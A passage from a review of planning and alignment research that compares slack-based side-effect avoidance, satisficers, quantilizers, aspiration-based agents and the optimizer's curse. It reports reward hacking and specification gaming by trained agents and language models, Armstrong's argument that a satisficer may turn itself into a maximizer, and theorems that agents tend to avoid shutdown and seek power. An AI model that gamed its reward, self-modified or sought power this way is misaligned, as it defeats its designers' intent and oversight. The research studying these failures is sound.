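Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, limit the extra cost directly. They rank the assigned task first and the avoidance of side effects second, and allow a fixed loss on the first objective, called the *slack*, for the sake of the second. They use Markov decision processes, which differ from classical planning in that an action can lead to several states with known probabilities, so the planner looks for a policy (a choice of action for every state) and compares expected costs. Written in terms of costs, the problem is to

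minimize N(π) subject to C(π) ≤ C\* + δ.

Here π is a policy, C(π) is its expected cost on the assigned task, C\* is the lowest possible expected cost, N(π) is the expected penalty for side effects, and δ is the slack.

Suppose the step from A to G in the four-state graph does damage, and the planner's model includes that damage. The route through A costs 6, and the harmless route through B costs 8. With a slack of 2, the limit is 8, so both routes qualify and the planner takes the route through B. With a slack of 1, the limit is 7, and only the damaging route qualifies. Bounded-suboptimal search with w = 4/3 also allows a plan of cost 8, but it does not favor the harmless route.

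The rules described so far differ most when the undamaging route is very expensive. The last column shows what happens if the step from B to G costs 1,000:

| Rule | Undamaging route costs 8 | Undamaging route costs 1,004 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | through A | through A |
| Slack of 1 | through A | through A |
| Slack of 2 | through B | through A |
| Cost plus a penalty of 5 for the damage | through B | through A |
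| Least damage at any cost | through B | through B |

A longer version of the work, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), includes a method for calculating the smallest slack that avoids all side effects:

1. Find the lowest expected cost of the task.
2. Remove every action that causes a side effect, and find the lowest expected cost again.
3. Return the difference, or infinity if the task has become impossible.

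On the four-state graph, removing the step from A to G raises the lowest cost from 6 to 8, so the smallest sufficient slack is 2. The planner has to solve the task optimally to find this slack, so setting it this way doesn't reduce the search.

To keep a policy within the slack δ, the planner can restrict each state to actions whose expected cost is at most (1 − γ)·δ above that of the best action. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later costs count for less. If every decision loses this much, the discounted losses add up to (1 − γ)·δ·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ.

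This rule is cautious, since with γ = 0.95, as in the experiments, a slack of 2 lets each decision lose only 0.1. Taken literally, the rule would exclude the route through B, because all of that route's extra cost comes from one decision. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions an earlier claim that ignoring such limits loses the guarantee but can still work well in practice.

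### Rugs and puddles

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested their approach on 15 × 15 grids. In one domain, a robot pushes a box to a goal as quickly as possible and dirties any rug it pushes the box across. In the other, a car can enter each cell at high speed for a cost of 1 or at low speed for a cost of 2. Driving through a puddle at high speed splashes water, with a penalty of 10 if pedestrians are nearby and 5 if not.

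Suppose a car has to cross three puddles, one of them next to pedestrians. If it drives fast the whole way, the penalty is 20. If we ignore discounting, slowing down for all three puddles requires a slack of 3. With a slack of 1, the car can slow down only once. It does best to slow down next to the pedestrians, which halves the penalty.

The robot and the car do not know these penalties in advance. They collect feedback, either from a person or by trying out actions in a simulator, train a model to predict the penalty for each action, and then plan again with the predicted penalties. Corrections, where a person stops the robot and names an acceptable action, needed the least data. Asking a person to approve or reject randomly chosen actions also reduced side effects considerably after 500 queries, if the person rejected every action with a side effect. Demonstrations were less reliable because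 they contain no information about states the demonstrator never visits.

When side effects were avoidable, the calculated slack was usually no more than 15 per cent of the task's expected cost. Saisubramanian and colleagues also tried slacks from 40 to 100 per cent of the calculated value. Penalties tended to fall as the slack grew, while the cost of the task rose only slightly. In tests where the box had to cross a rug, no finite slack could avoid all damage, so they set the slack to 15 per cent. The robot still learned to do less damage.

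An earlier method, adapted for comparison, subtracts a weighted penalty from the task reward. The adapted version did poorly with a learned model of the side effects, but with a perfect model it sometimes came close to the best possible result.

### Side effects that the planner cannot represent

All of these methods depend on a description of the world that includes the damage. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that a planner can't protect a vase if it can't represent that the vase is broken. People usually write classical planning domains for one purpose and leave out everything else. Klassen and colleagues expect that planners will in future learn more general descriptions from data, which would let them represent many more side effects, although a learned description may also be wrong.

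A planner can also learn the penalties from feedback, but this approach has the same limit. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the floor type from the robot's state description, the robot could no longer connect the damage with the rug, and it performed worse. They suggest that a person can sometimes change the surroundings instead, for example by moving the rug.

Feedback also takes people's time, so the robot in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) chooses which states to ask about and what form the question takes, based on how much it expects to learn and how much effort an answer takes. Its planner combines the task reward and the learned penalty using fixed weights, with no slack.

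A list of goals to protect can also be incomplete. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot may disrupt its surroundings more to preserve the listed goals, and so block goals that nobody thought to include.

### A second objective to optimize

These planners have a second objective, minimizing side effects, which they pursue as thoroughly as an ordinary planner minimizes cost. Neither approach limits the optimization itself, which quantilizers are meant to do.

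Any error in the second objective can therefore lead the planner to a worse plan. For example, minimizing changed facts produced a plan that blocked a goal the ordinary plan had left achievable, and Pozanco and colleagues' simpler method sometimes returned plans that changed more facts than the minimum-cost plan.

Klassen and colleagues quote a more serious worry from a 2016 paper on AI safety, that an agent trying to keep the world as it was will also resist changes that come from nature or from other agents. They reply that this hardly matters in classical planning, where nothing changes unless the planner acts. Their reply doesn't apply when agents act at the same time, a case their approach does not cover.

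The slack limits how much performance on the assigned task the planner can give up for the second objective. Within that limit, the planner may still give up a lot for a small improvement in the second objective. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that it will use all of the slack even if the last part barely reduces the penalty.

A penalty can reduce useful activity as well as damage. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested this with language-model agents that do favours for each other, some of which harm a team that isn't present. With a penalty for such harm, the share of harmful outcomes among favours set up as traps fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

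### Choosing the slack and the order

The calculated slack is only a starting point, because a user may find it too high, and no finite value exists when side effects are unavoidable. In either case, someone has to decide how much worse than the best possible result the task may go. Like the factor w, a slack is relative to that result, so a user can choose it without knowing C\*.

A related method penalizes actions that greatly change an agent's ability to pursue other objectives. The strength of that penalty is normally constant, but *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts it while the system runs and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

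The condition C(π) ≤ C\* + δ does not depend on the size of the damage. With a slack of 1, the planner on the four-state graph takes the route through A whether the damage is a scratch or a collapsed bridge. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept this because they restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. They argue that in those cases a user may prefer some dirt on the rug to a robot that takes ten times as long.

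For more serious harm, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reverses the order by putting a limit on harm to others first and having the system pursue its own objective only within that limit. If the limit forbids the damage on the four-state graph, the planner takes the route through B even at a cost of 1,004. If that route did not exist, the planner would have no acceptable plan.

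The right order of objectives can also depend on where the system is. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, describe a car that puts travel time first on a highway and pedestrian safety first in a busy part of a city. Their algorithm computes a policy for each context and combines them. The combined policy can trap the car in a loop, for example if the policy on each side of a boundary sends it back across. The algorithm therefore checks that the goal is reachable from every state. If not, it recomputes the policies of the less important contexts first and keeps those of the more important ones fixed for as long as it can.

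## Satisficers and quantilizers proposed for AI safety

The planners in the previous section add an objective, but still pursue each objective as far as they can. Some researchers in AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, would rather build agents that don't maximize at all. They worry that a written objective is usually only a *proxy* for the intended one. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the alignment research institute MIRI, describes a system that has to make money on the stock market. If its objective counts only profit, a plan that also crashes the market isn't penalized.

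### When a proxy parts from the intention

A proxy can match the intended objective well for ordinary behaviour and still fail for the behaviour that scores highest. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives several examples. In the boat-racing game Coastrunners, a system trained to maximize its score drove in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated creatures evolved for speed grew large legs and fell over.

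*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) looked for similar behaviour in small grid worlds. Each world had a score that the agent observed and a hidden score that measured what the designer wanted. In one world, agents took a shortcut through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed score and 13.39 on the hidden score, where about 40 was possible on both. In another world, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single reward tile instead of completing laps.

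The prompts did not describe the goal, so the models' ignorance of it may explain part of the gap. When the researchers told one model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, out of about 45. Training smaller models directly on the observed reward widened the gap, which the researchers attribute to the models settling on a rewarding strategy before discovering the safe one. It is unclear whether a less ambitious objective would fix this failure to explore.

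Best-of-n sampling tests the effect of stronger optimization more directly. A language model writes n answers, and a reward model (a program that predicts how good an answer is) picks the one it scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately made a reward model inaccurate at the top of its range. As n grew, the true quality of the chosen answers eventually fell. Because the error was introduced on purpose, the experiment shows how the failure works but doesn't measure how common it is.

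### Armstrong's argument against satisficers

An obvious remedy is an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold t. Alignment researchers call this agent a satisficer, in a sense close to Simon's. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and expected utility is its probability-weighted average over the possible outcomes.

In Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), utility is the number of paperclips made and t is 9. The agent can stop once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. Armstrong argues that such an agent may still be as dangerous as a maximizer:

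1. A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. Expected utility is therefore at least as high with a maximizer in charge.
2. If the satisficer has a strategy that reaches t, it can also reach t by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the strategy to that.
3. If the strategy is complicated and the change is simple, the change is the easier way to reach t.

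The second step shows only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable, not that the satisficer prefers it. The definition of a satisficer does not specify how it chooses among acceptable options, and several commenters on the post objected to this gap. If 100 options meet the threshold and one creates a maximizer, an agent that chooses among them at random has a 1 per cent chance of creating a maximizer. An agent that takes the easiest acceptable option is more likely to create one, for the reason given in the third step.

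A satisficer can sometimes meet its threshold only by becoming a maximizer. One commenter imagines a game show in which a contestant who loses a coin toss gets 8 paperclips. A contestant who wins is offered 9 but gets 10 by turning them down. A satisficer with a threshold of t = 9 that takes the first sufficient offer has an expected payoff of (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below its threshold. If it becomes a maximizer before the toss, it will turn down the 9, and its expected payoff rises to (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

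As another commenter replied, an agent that chooses a complete strategy in advance can plan to refuse the 9 without modifying itself. It still behaves like a maximizer, because only the best strategy reaches the threshold. If t were 8.5, both strategies would pass and the agent would have no need to change. The argument is thus strongest when the threshold is close to the best achievable result.

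Armstrong's argument also assumes that at least one available action changes the agent's decision rule or builds another agent, that this action takes little effort, and that the agent can predict its effects. Armstrong sets aside cases where others punish an agent for being a maximizer. A planner whose only actions are loading, unloading and driving can't change its decision rule or build another agent. A system that writes and runs programs may be able to, and it is hard to write a ban that covers every way of building a maximizer.

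A threshold on expected utility also lets a satisficer accept extreme long shots. A gamble with a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips has an expected utility of 10, so the satisficer with t = 9 would accept it. Capping utility at 9 paperclips makes the gamble almost worthless. But an agent that maximizes capped utility is still a maximizer, and Armstrong points out that it might count its paperclips obsessively, since each count makes it slightly more certain that it has enough.

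### Sampling from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different rule, called a *quantilizer*, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It works in four steps:

1. Start with a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the best actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability.
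4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it approaches the best action that the base distribution could produce. Suppose a company wants a system to raise its reported profit:

| Action | Utility | Base probability | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsify the accounts | 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 |
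| Find a clever improvement | 10 | 0.099 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Make a routine improvement | 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Change nothing | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The first two actions make up exactly a tenth of the base probability, so the quantilizer keeps those two and multiplies their probabilities by 10. The quantilizer almost always finds a clever improvement, while the maximizer always falsifies the accounts.

The safety guarantee follows from this multiplication. Let p(a) be the base probability of action a, and P(a) the quantilizer's probability of choosing it. Then P(a) is at most p(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that the action does, and c(a) is never negative, then

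Σ P(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) × Σ p(a)·c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. For example, if harm means the probability of a disaster and the base risk is 0.001, then q = 0.01 limits the risk to 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. The risk reaches this limit only if all the harmful actions are among the top 1 per cent. If harm is unrelated to the ranking, the risk stays at 0.001. With q = 0.001, the limit would be 1, so it would give no protection.

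This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. The quantilizer also has the highest expected utility of any rule with the same guarantee. All the harm might come from one unknown action, so a rule with this guarantee cannot give any action more than 1/q times its base probability. The quantilizer maximizes expected utility within that limit by giving the highest-ranked actions the maximum allowed probability and the rest none.

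MIRI presents this as an answer to objections like Armstrong's. Building a maximizer can be a good way to satisfice, but a quantilizer will rarely build one if that action is rare in the base distribution. If the action's base probability is 1 in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 builds a maximizer with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

### Limits of the guarantee

The protection this bound gives depends on the base distribution. If ordinary behaviour is already risky, multiplying that risk by 100 may be unacceptable. MIRI reports that quantilizers also do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Large benefits may offset large harms in the base distribution, but a quantilizer is not guaranteed to preserve that balance.

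Repeated use can weaken the bound much further. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make each action 100 times as likely as in the base distribution. Over three independent decisions, it can make a particular sequence 100<sup>3</sup>, or a million, times as likely. This matters if harm comes from a combination of actions, such as buying three chemicals that are dangerous only together. If each decision does its own separate harm, the total expected harm is still at most 100 times that of the base distribution.

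An agent can avoid this by quantilizing once over complete plans, but then it needs a trusted distribution over those plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* keeps the decisions separate and extends the method to Markov decision processes, with a polynomial-time algorithm. It assumes that the costs of different decisions are independent, which does not hold for the chemicals.

The inequality that limits harm also limits success. If people would have a one in a billion chance of solving a research problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in 10 million chance. To succeed reliably, it would need a q of about one in a billion, and the bound would then allow a billion times the base harm. Quantilizers are therefore better suited to tasks that people sometimes do well than to tasks that almost nobody has managed.

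Carey shows that the direction of the proxy's error matters too. The proofs assume that, on average, demonstrations do a reasonable job of covering what the proxy leaves out. If the proxy's underestimates of true performance are limited in size but its overestimates are not, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If only the overestimates are limited, copying the demonstrations or maximizing the proxy gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither is limited, only copying has a guarantee.

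### Experiments with trained systems

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the recordings with the highest proxy scores, for several values of q down to 0.01. Carey compared them with a system that imitated all the recordings and one trained to maximize the proxy:

| Task | Recordings | Proxy | What the maximizer did |
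|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | distance to the right | stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | forward lean | leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | game score | trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers achieved better true performance than the maximizer in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better in Hopper, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Video Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee, so the theory didn't predict where the method would help most. The trained networks only approximated a true quantilizer, which may explain part of the difference.

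Best-of-n sampling in language models is closely related to quantilization. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the n samples, which happens with at most n times the answer's base probability. The expected harm is therefore at most n times that of a single sample, so n = 100 gives the same limit as q = 0.01. The fall in true quality in the 2025 experiment is compatible with this limit, which does not guarantee an improvement. The researchers could avoid the fall by stopping at the right n or by choosing among the samples less strictly.

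*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward model's scores for answers that are unusual for the language model, because those scores may be accurate only for typical answers. Like a quantilizer, this method uses ordinary behaviour to judge where the scores can be trusted, but it still picks the answer with the highest adjusted score.

Developers also commonly train language models with a penalty for moving away from an earlier version. So, according to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, staying close to a safe policy does not make quantilizers distinctive, and the important part is the optimality theorem. The penalty does not limit each action's probability. Carey proves that methods which maximize a weighted sum of reward and imitation can do arbitrarily badly when the reward is wrong. How to train an actual quantilizer is still an open problem, according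 to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives theoretical support for some limit of this kind. It proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable maximizer of a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. An agent can still gain from using the proxy if it is constrained strongly enough to stay close to policies chosen without it.

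In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), a language model maximizes one reward while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. The researchers scored answers for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0 and found that about 90 per cent of those above −12 were harmless, so higher scores may add little for users. But the method still maximizes the main reward, which makes it closer to planning with a limit on side effects than to satisficing.

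*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tests a reward that is limited by design. The agent has a drive, like hunger, and gets a reward whenever the drive falls. If hunger goes from 10 to 4 and then to 0, the rewards are 6 and 4. The total for an episode is always the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so the agent here cannot collect more than 10. Other researchers had proposed such rewards as safer because they reduce the incentive for extreme actions. In several tasks, a standard learning algorithm still exploited the signal by lowering the drive without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The cap limits how much an agent can gain by cheating, but cheating can be the easiest way to earn the full reward.

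### Why satisficers can also keep their options open

Another worry about maximizers is that many different goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that this tendency does not depend on maximization. They illustrate it with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man either dies at once by meeting a ghost or survives and reaches an apple or a cherry.

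Suppose the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, in any order. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the two outcomes that are good enough. These are the probabilities of survival:

| Utility of apple, cherry, ghost | Maximizer | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0 | 0.5 |

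The satisficer is more likely to survive than to die in two of the six cases, and equally likely to do either in the other four. Averaged over all six, both agents survive two thirds of the time.

The general theorem applies to *retargetable* decision rules, meaning that changing the goal can switch their choice from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose a larger set of outcomes contains n copies of a smaller one, as the two fruits are two copies of the ghost. Then for any utility function, the rearrangements of it that make the larger set more likely outnumber those that make it less likely by at least n to 1. Staying alive usually leaves more outcomes within reach, so most rearrangements favour it. The theorem covers satisficers, quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, and even agents that minimize utility.

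The theorem also covers an agent that ignores utility and picks one of the three outcomes at random, which again survives two thirds of the time. The tendency therefore comes from the number of outcomes that require survival, not from any effort to survive. Lowering a satisficer's threshold does not remove it. The implications for real systems depend on whether their goals resemble a random rearrangement, and designers don't choose goals that way. *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, examines how far this and similar theorems support predictions of existential risk.

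Turner and Tadepalli name exceptions to their results, including systems whose decisions are not retargetable. Their result for quantilizers also requires every option to have the same base probability. Taylor's proposal relies on a base distribution that makes dangerous options rare, so the theorem does not establish how such a quantilizer behaves. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable learning methods to be more retargetable, because an agent can pursue distant outcomes only if it can find them. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an older algorithm never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could make it leave.

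### Aiming for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) replaces the threshold with a range that can also have an upper limit. The user chooses some quantities to track and a set of acceptable expected totals, called an *aspiration*. One example is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The project's description, *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, contrasts this with quantilizers, which still rank actions by a utility function.

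The agent has a model of its environment and works out in advance which expected totals it can achieve from each state. With only one quantity, it then acts as follows:

1. Choose a candidate action by any rule.
2. If that action would lead to totals outside the range, find a second action that errs in the other direction.
3. Choose between the two at random, giving the candidate the highest probability that keeps the expected total within the range.
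4. After acting, set a range for the next state that is achievable from there and still fulfils the original aspiration.

In the four-state graph, the route through A costs 6 and the route through B costs 8. Suppose the aspiration is an expected cost between 6.5 and 7.5. If the candidate is B, the agent takes B with probability 0.75 and A with probability 0.25, for an expected cost of 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 6 = 7.5.

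Dima and colleagues prove that their algorithm fulfils any achievable aspiration, but only on average. In the example, no single run costs between 6.5 and 7.5. An agent could also fulfil an aspiration by mixing very good outcomes with very bad ones, so they suggest preferring actions that keep variation low.

An upper limit makes Armstrong's shortcut less attractive. A commenter on the 2011 post observed that an agent whose target is between 8 and 11 paperclips has a reason not to become a maximizer, because a maximizer would make too many. Dima and colleagues show that their agent can move away from maximizing even if the user asks only for "at least e". The agent starts with a range from e up to the highest achievable total, but the range tends to shrink as it passes from state to state and may end up below the maximum.

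The free choice in the first step also allows for safety rules. One rule favours actions that lead to states from which the agent could not make the future very unpredictable, even if it malfunctioned. Another favours actions close to a default policy, such as one learned from people. Dima and colleagues advise only making actions that score well on these measures more likely, rather than optimizing the measures fully, in case they are flawed too.

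Turner and Tadepalli's theorem for general decision rules covers those that depend only on the expected utilities of the options, so it doesn't apply to an agent that also considers how unpredictable it could make the future. This removes one argument that such an agent would tend to seek power, but doesn't prove that the safety rules work. The paper's numerical experiments measured how much computation the algorithm needs in small random environments and didn't test how safely it behaves.

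The algorithm also requires a complete model with finitely many states, none of which the agent can visit twice. However, early experiments with one quantity suggest that an agent could instead learn the policies it needs, which are those that minimize and maximize that quantity. The agent therefore has to solve two optimization problems to find which totals are achievable before it can aim for one in between.

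## Saving computation versus limiting what a system does

Planning researchers accept suboptimal plans because optimal ones take too long to find. The alignment researchers who propose satisficers and quantilizers would accept less than the highest score because the behaviour that earns it may be harmful. A faster computer weakens only the first reason. A user who chose w = 2 because w = 1 took all night can switch to w = 1 once that search takes a minute. A user who distrusts the objective has more reason for caution on the faster computer, because a stronger search is more likely to find a plan that scores well and does harm.

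In *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, written in the 1980s, Hansson and Mayer (2013) justify satisficing by the computation it saves. In their example, a general needs a battle plan. One colonel can produce a brilliant and safe plan in three days, and another can produce a riskier one in three hours. If time is short enough, the general picks the second colonel, although he would prefer the first colonel's plan if both were ready. Hansson and Mayer conclude that the quality of a solution should include the effort of finding it, and that a satisficing solution can be the best one by this measure. This account doesn't limit what the general does, and he would switch to the first colonel if that colonel learned to work in three hours.

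Other work treats restraint as an aim in itself. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) develops safety mechanisms for artificial general intelligence, including an interlock explicitly designed to limit the agent's power. The paper calls this design goal somewhat under-explored.

### Four questions about each method

The table compares what each method limits, what determines the choice among the plans it allows, whether the limit stays the same on a faster computer, and whether the limit covers effects that the model leaves out. The answers are inferences from how each method works, not results that its developers report.

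| Method | What it limits | What picks among acceptable plans | Same limit on a faster computer? | Covers effects missing from the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A\* | cost, to C\* | tie-breaking | yes | no |
| Weighted A\*, focal search | cost, to w × C\* | g + w·h, or a separate guide | yes | no |
| Greedy search | nothing | lowest h | no limit | no |
| LAMA with a deadline | search time | lowest cost found so far | no, it reaches cheaper plans | no |
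| Potential search | cost, to a budget C | highest (C − g)/h | yes | no |
| Top-quality planning | cost of each plan offered | a person | yes | if the person notices them |
| Planning with a slack | loss on the assigned task, to δ | lowest penalty for known side effects | yes | no |
| Satisficer | expected utility, which must reach t | not specified | yes | no |
| Quantilizer | probability of each action, to 1/q times its base probability | chance, weighted by the base distribution | yes | yes, relative to the base distribution |
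| Aspiration-based agent | expected totals, to a range | any rule, including safety rules | yes | only if a rule favours ordinary behaviour |

Most of these methods still optimize something when they choose among acceptable plans. Even potential search, which only has to meet a budget, maximizes a ratio.

The quantity a search optimizes can decide which plan a user gets. In the counter example from Cushing and colleagues, a program counts up or down by 1, and wrapping around costs half the range. With ten bits and a goal of 717, counting up takes 717 actions and costs 717, while counting down takes 307 actions and costs 818. If the user accepts the first plan found, a search by cost returns the plan that counts up and a search by length returns the plan that counts down, although either plan would satisfy a request for any plan.

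### Damage outside the model

On the four-state graph, the route through A costs 6 and the route through B costs 8. Suppose one of them does damage that the states, goal and costs don't represent. The task description is the same whichever route does the damage, so each algorithm returns the same plan in both cases.

Optimal search takes the route through A and greedy search takes the route through B, so each causes the damage only if it is on that route. Weighted A\* takes A with w = 1.5 and B with w = 2. Potential search takes A with a budget of 7 and B with a budget of 9. If the damage is equally likely to be on either route, each of these searches causes it with probability 1/2.

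A limit on cost therefore neither favors nor rules out a plan because of harm that the cost does not measure, and it can even make such harm unavoidable. If the budget is 7 and the route through A causes damage, the only acceptable plan takes that route.

A deadline is just as arbitrary. LAMA finds the route through B after two expansions and the route through A after five. If the route through A causes the damage, a slow computer that completes only two expansions before the deadline returns the harmless route, while a faster one that completes five returns the harmful one. If the route through B causes the damage, the faster computer returns the harmless route.

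A quantilizer can do better because its base distribution may reflect knowledge missing from the model. Suppose drivers who know the area take the damaging route only 2 per cent of the time, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 ranks route A ahead of route B by cost. If the damage is on A, the quantilizer keeps all of A's 2 per cent and 8 per cent from B, so it takes A with probability 0.2. If the damage is on B, it keeps only A and avoids the damage. The quantilizer gets this protection only if the drivers know something the planner doesn't.

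### The optimizer's curse

Stopping early might also be safer, because every model contains errors and a planner that compares more plans has more chances to find one that looks good only because of those errors.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this effect for anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their simplest example. Three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates overstates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average overestimate is 1.54.

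Ben-Haim also gives a short proof. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best:

1. The disappointment is the estimate of i minus the true value of i.
2. This is at least the estimate of i minus the true value of j, because no option is worth more than j.
3. That in turn is at least the estimate of j minus the true value of j, because no estimate is higher than i's.
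4. The last difference averages 0, because the estimates are unbiased. The average disappointment is therefore at least 0.

Classical planning assumes that action costs are exact, so the curse affects the stated cost of a finished plan only if the model is wrong. Suppose the two routes on the four-state graph have listed costs of 6 and 8, but both really cost 7. A\* picks the route listed at 6, which costs 1 more than expected, while greedy search picks the route listed at 8, which costs 1 less. The true costs are equal, so optimizing doesn't lead A\* to a worse route.

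The optimizer's curse means that the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated, but the option with the highest estimate can still be the best choice. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their earlier figures for three options with different true values. If the options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the one with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.54 on average, but it is the best option 73 per cent of the time. Even if every other pick were the worst option, the choice would be worth 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 on average, compared with 0 for a random choice.

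Smith and Winkler therefore recommend adjusting the estimates rather than stopping early. They move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and move noisier estimates further. Suppose that options of some kind are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Option X has an estimate of 10 with a typical error of 4, and option Y has an estimate of 8 with a typical error of 1. If all the distributions are normal, the adjusted values are 6 for X and 7.4 for Y. The chooser still picks the option with the highest value, which is now Y.

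Ben-Haim asks where these probabilities are supposed to come from and offers "robust-satisficing" as an alternative. The chooser sets a required value and takes the option that can tolerate the largest error before it falls short:

margin = (estimate − required value)/size of error.

With a required value of 6, the margin is 4/4 = 1 for X and 2/1 = 2 for Y, so Y is the safer choice. With a required value of 9, Y's estimate falls short and the chooser must take X. This connects satisficing with caution, but the caution comes from maximizing the margin, and little caution remains when the required value is high.

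Potential search uses a similar ranking. If the error in h is proportional to h, the margin for a budget C is (C − g − h)/h. This equals (C − g)/h − 1, so it puts states in the same order as (C − g)/h. The margin allows only for errors in the heuristic, not for errors in the action costs.

A satisficer that ignores the margin also systematically overvalues the options it accepts. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes this effect, which occurs when someone accepts an uncertain option because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. In the example where every option is worth 0, if the chooser takes the first one with an estimate above 1, the accepted estimate averages about 1.53, so the disappointment is almost as large as from picking the best of ten.

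### Stronger search with a flawed model

Machine translation provides an extreme case in which weaker search gives better results. A translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation, and a search looks for a likely one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, compared the usual beam search with an exact search that always finds the most probable translation. They measured quality with BLEU, a score for similarity to a human translation:

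- Beam search, which kept ten candidates, missed the most probable translation for 57.7 per cent of sentences and scored 30.3.
- Exact search never missed it and scored 2.1. For 51.8 per cent of sentences, the most probable translation was empty.

Each added word lowers a translation's probability, so a model can assign a higher probability to an empty translation than to a long, correct one. Beam search usually drops the empty translation early, when many possible first words still look more likely, and this search error hides the model's flaw.

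Stahlberg and Byrne call it highly unsatisfactory that the system needs the right amount of search error. To remove the effect of the model's bias toward overly short translations, they forced exact search to match the length of the human translations on about half of the sentences. It then scored 37.9, slightly better than beam search at 37.0. Weaker search was better only when that bias could affect the results.

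Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, found a similar dependence in simulated robots. Their planners use a learned model to predict the result of a sequence of movements, and search for the sequence whose predicted result is closest to a goal image. In PushT, where a robot pushes a block into position and the models are accurate, making the search four times larger raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96 with one model and from 68 to 70 with another.

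In Metaworld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, the models make larger errors. The larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43 with one model and rose from 27 to 34 with the other, an increase that could be due to chance. These results don't clearly show that the larger search made the plans either better or worse.

In another test, the robot planned without the model by carrying out the average of 30 recorded demonstrations, and it succeeded on 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks. When the model picked one of the same 30 demonstrations, the robot succeeded on at most 87. The averaging method selects demonstrations that end with the hand in the right place, and without that information it solved only 13 tasks.

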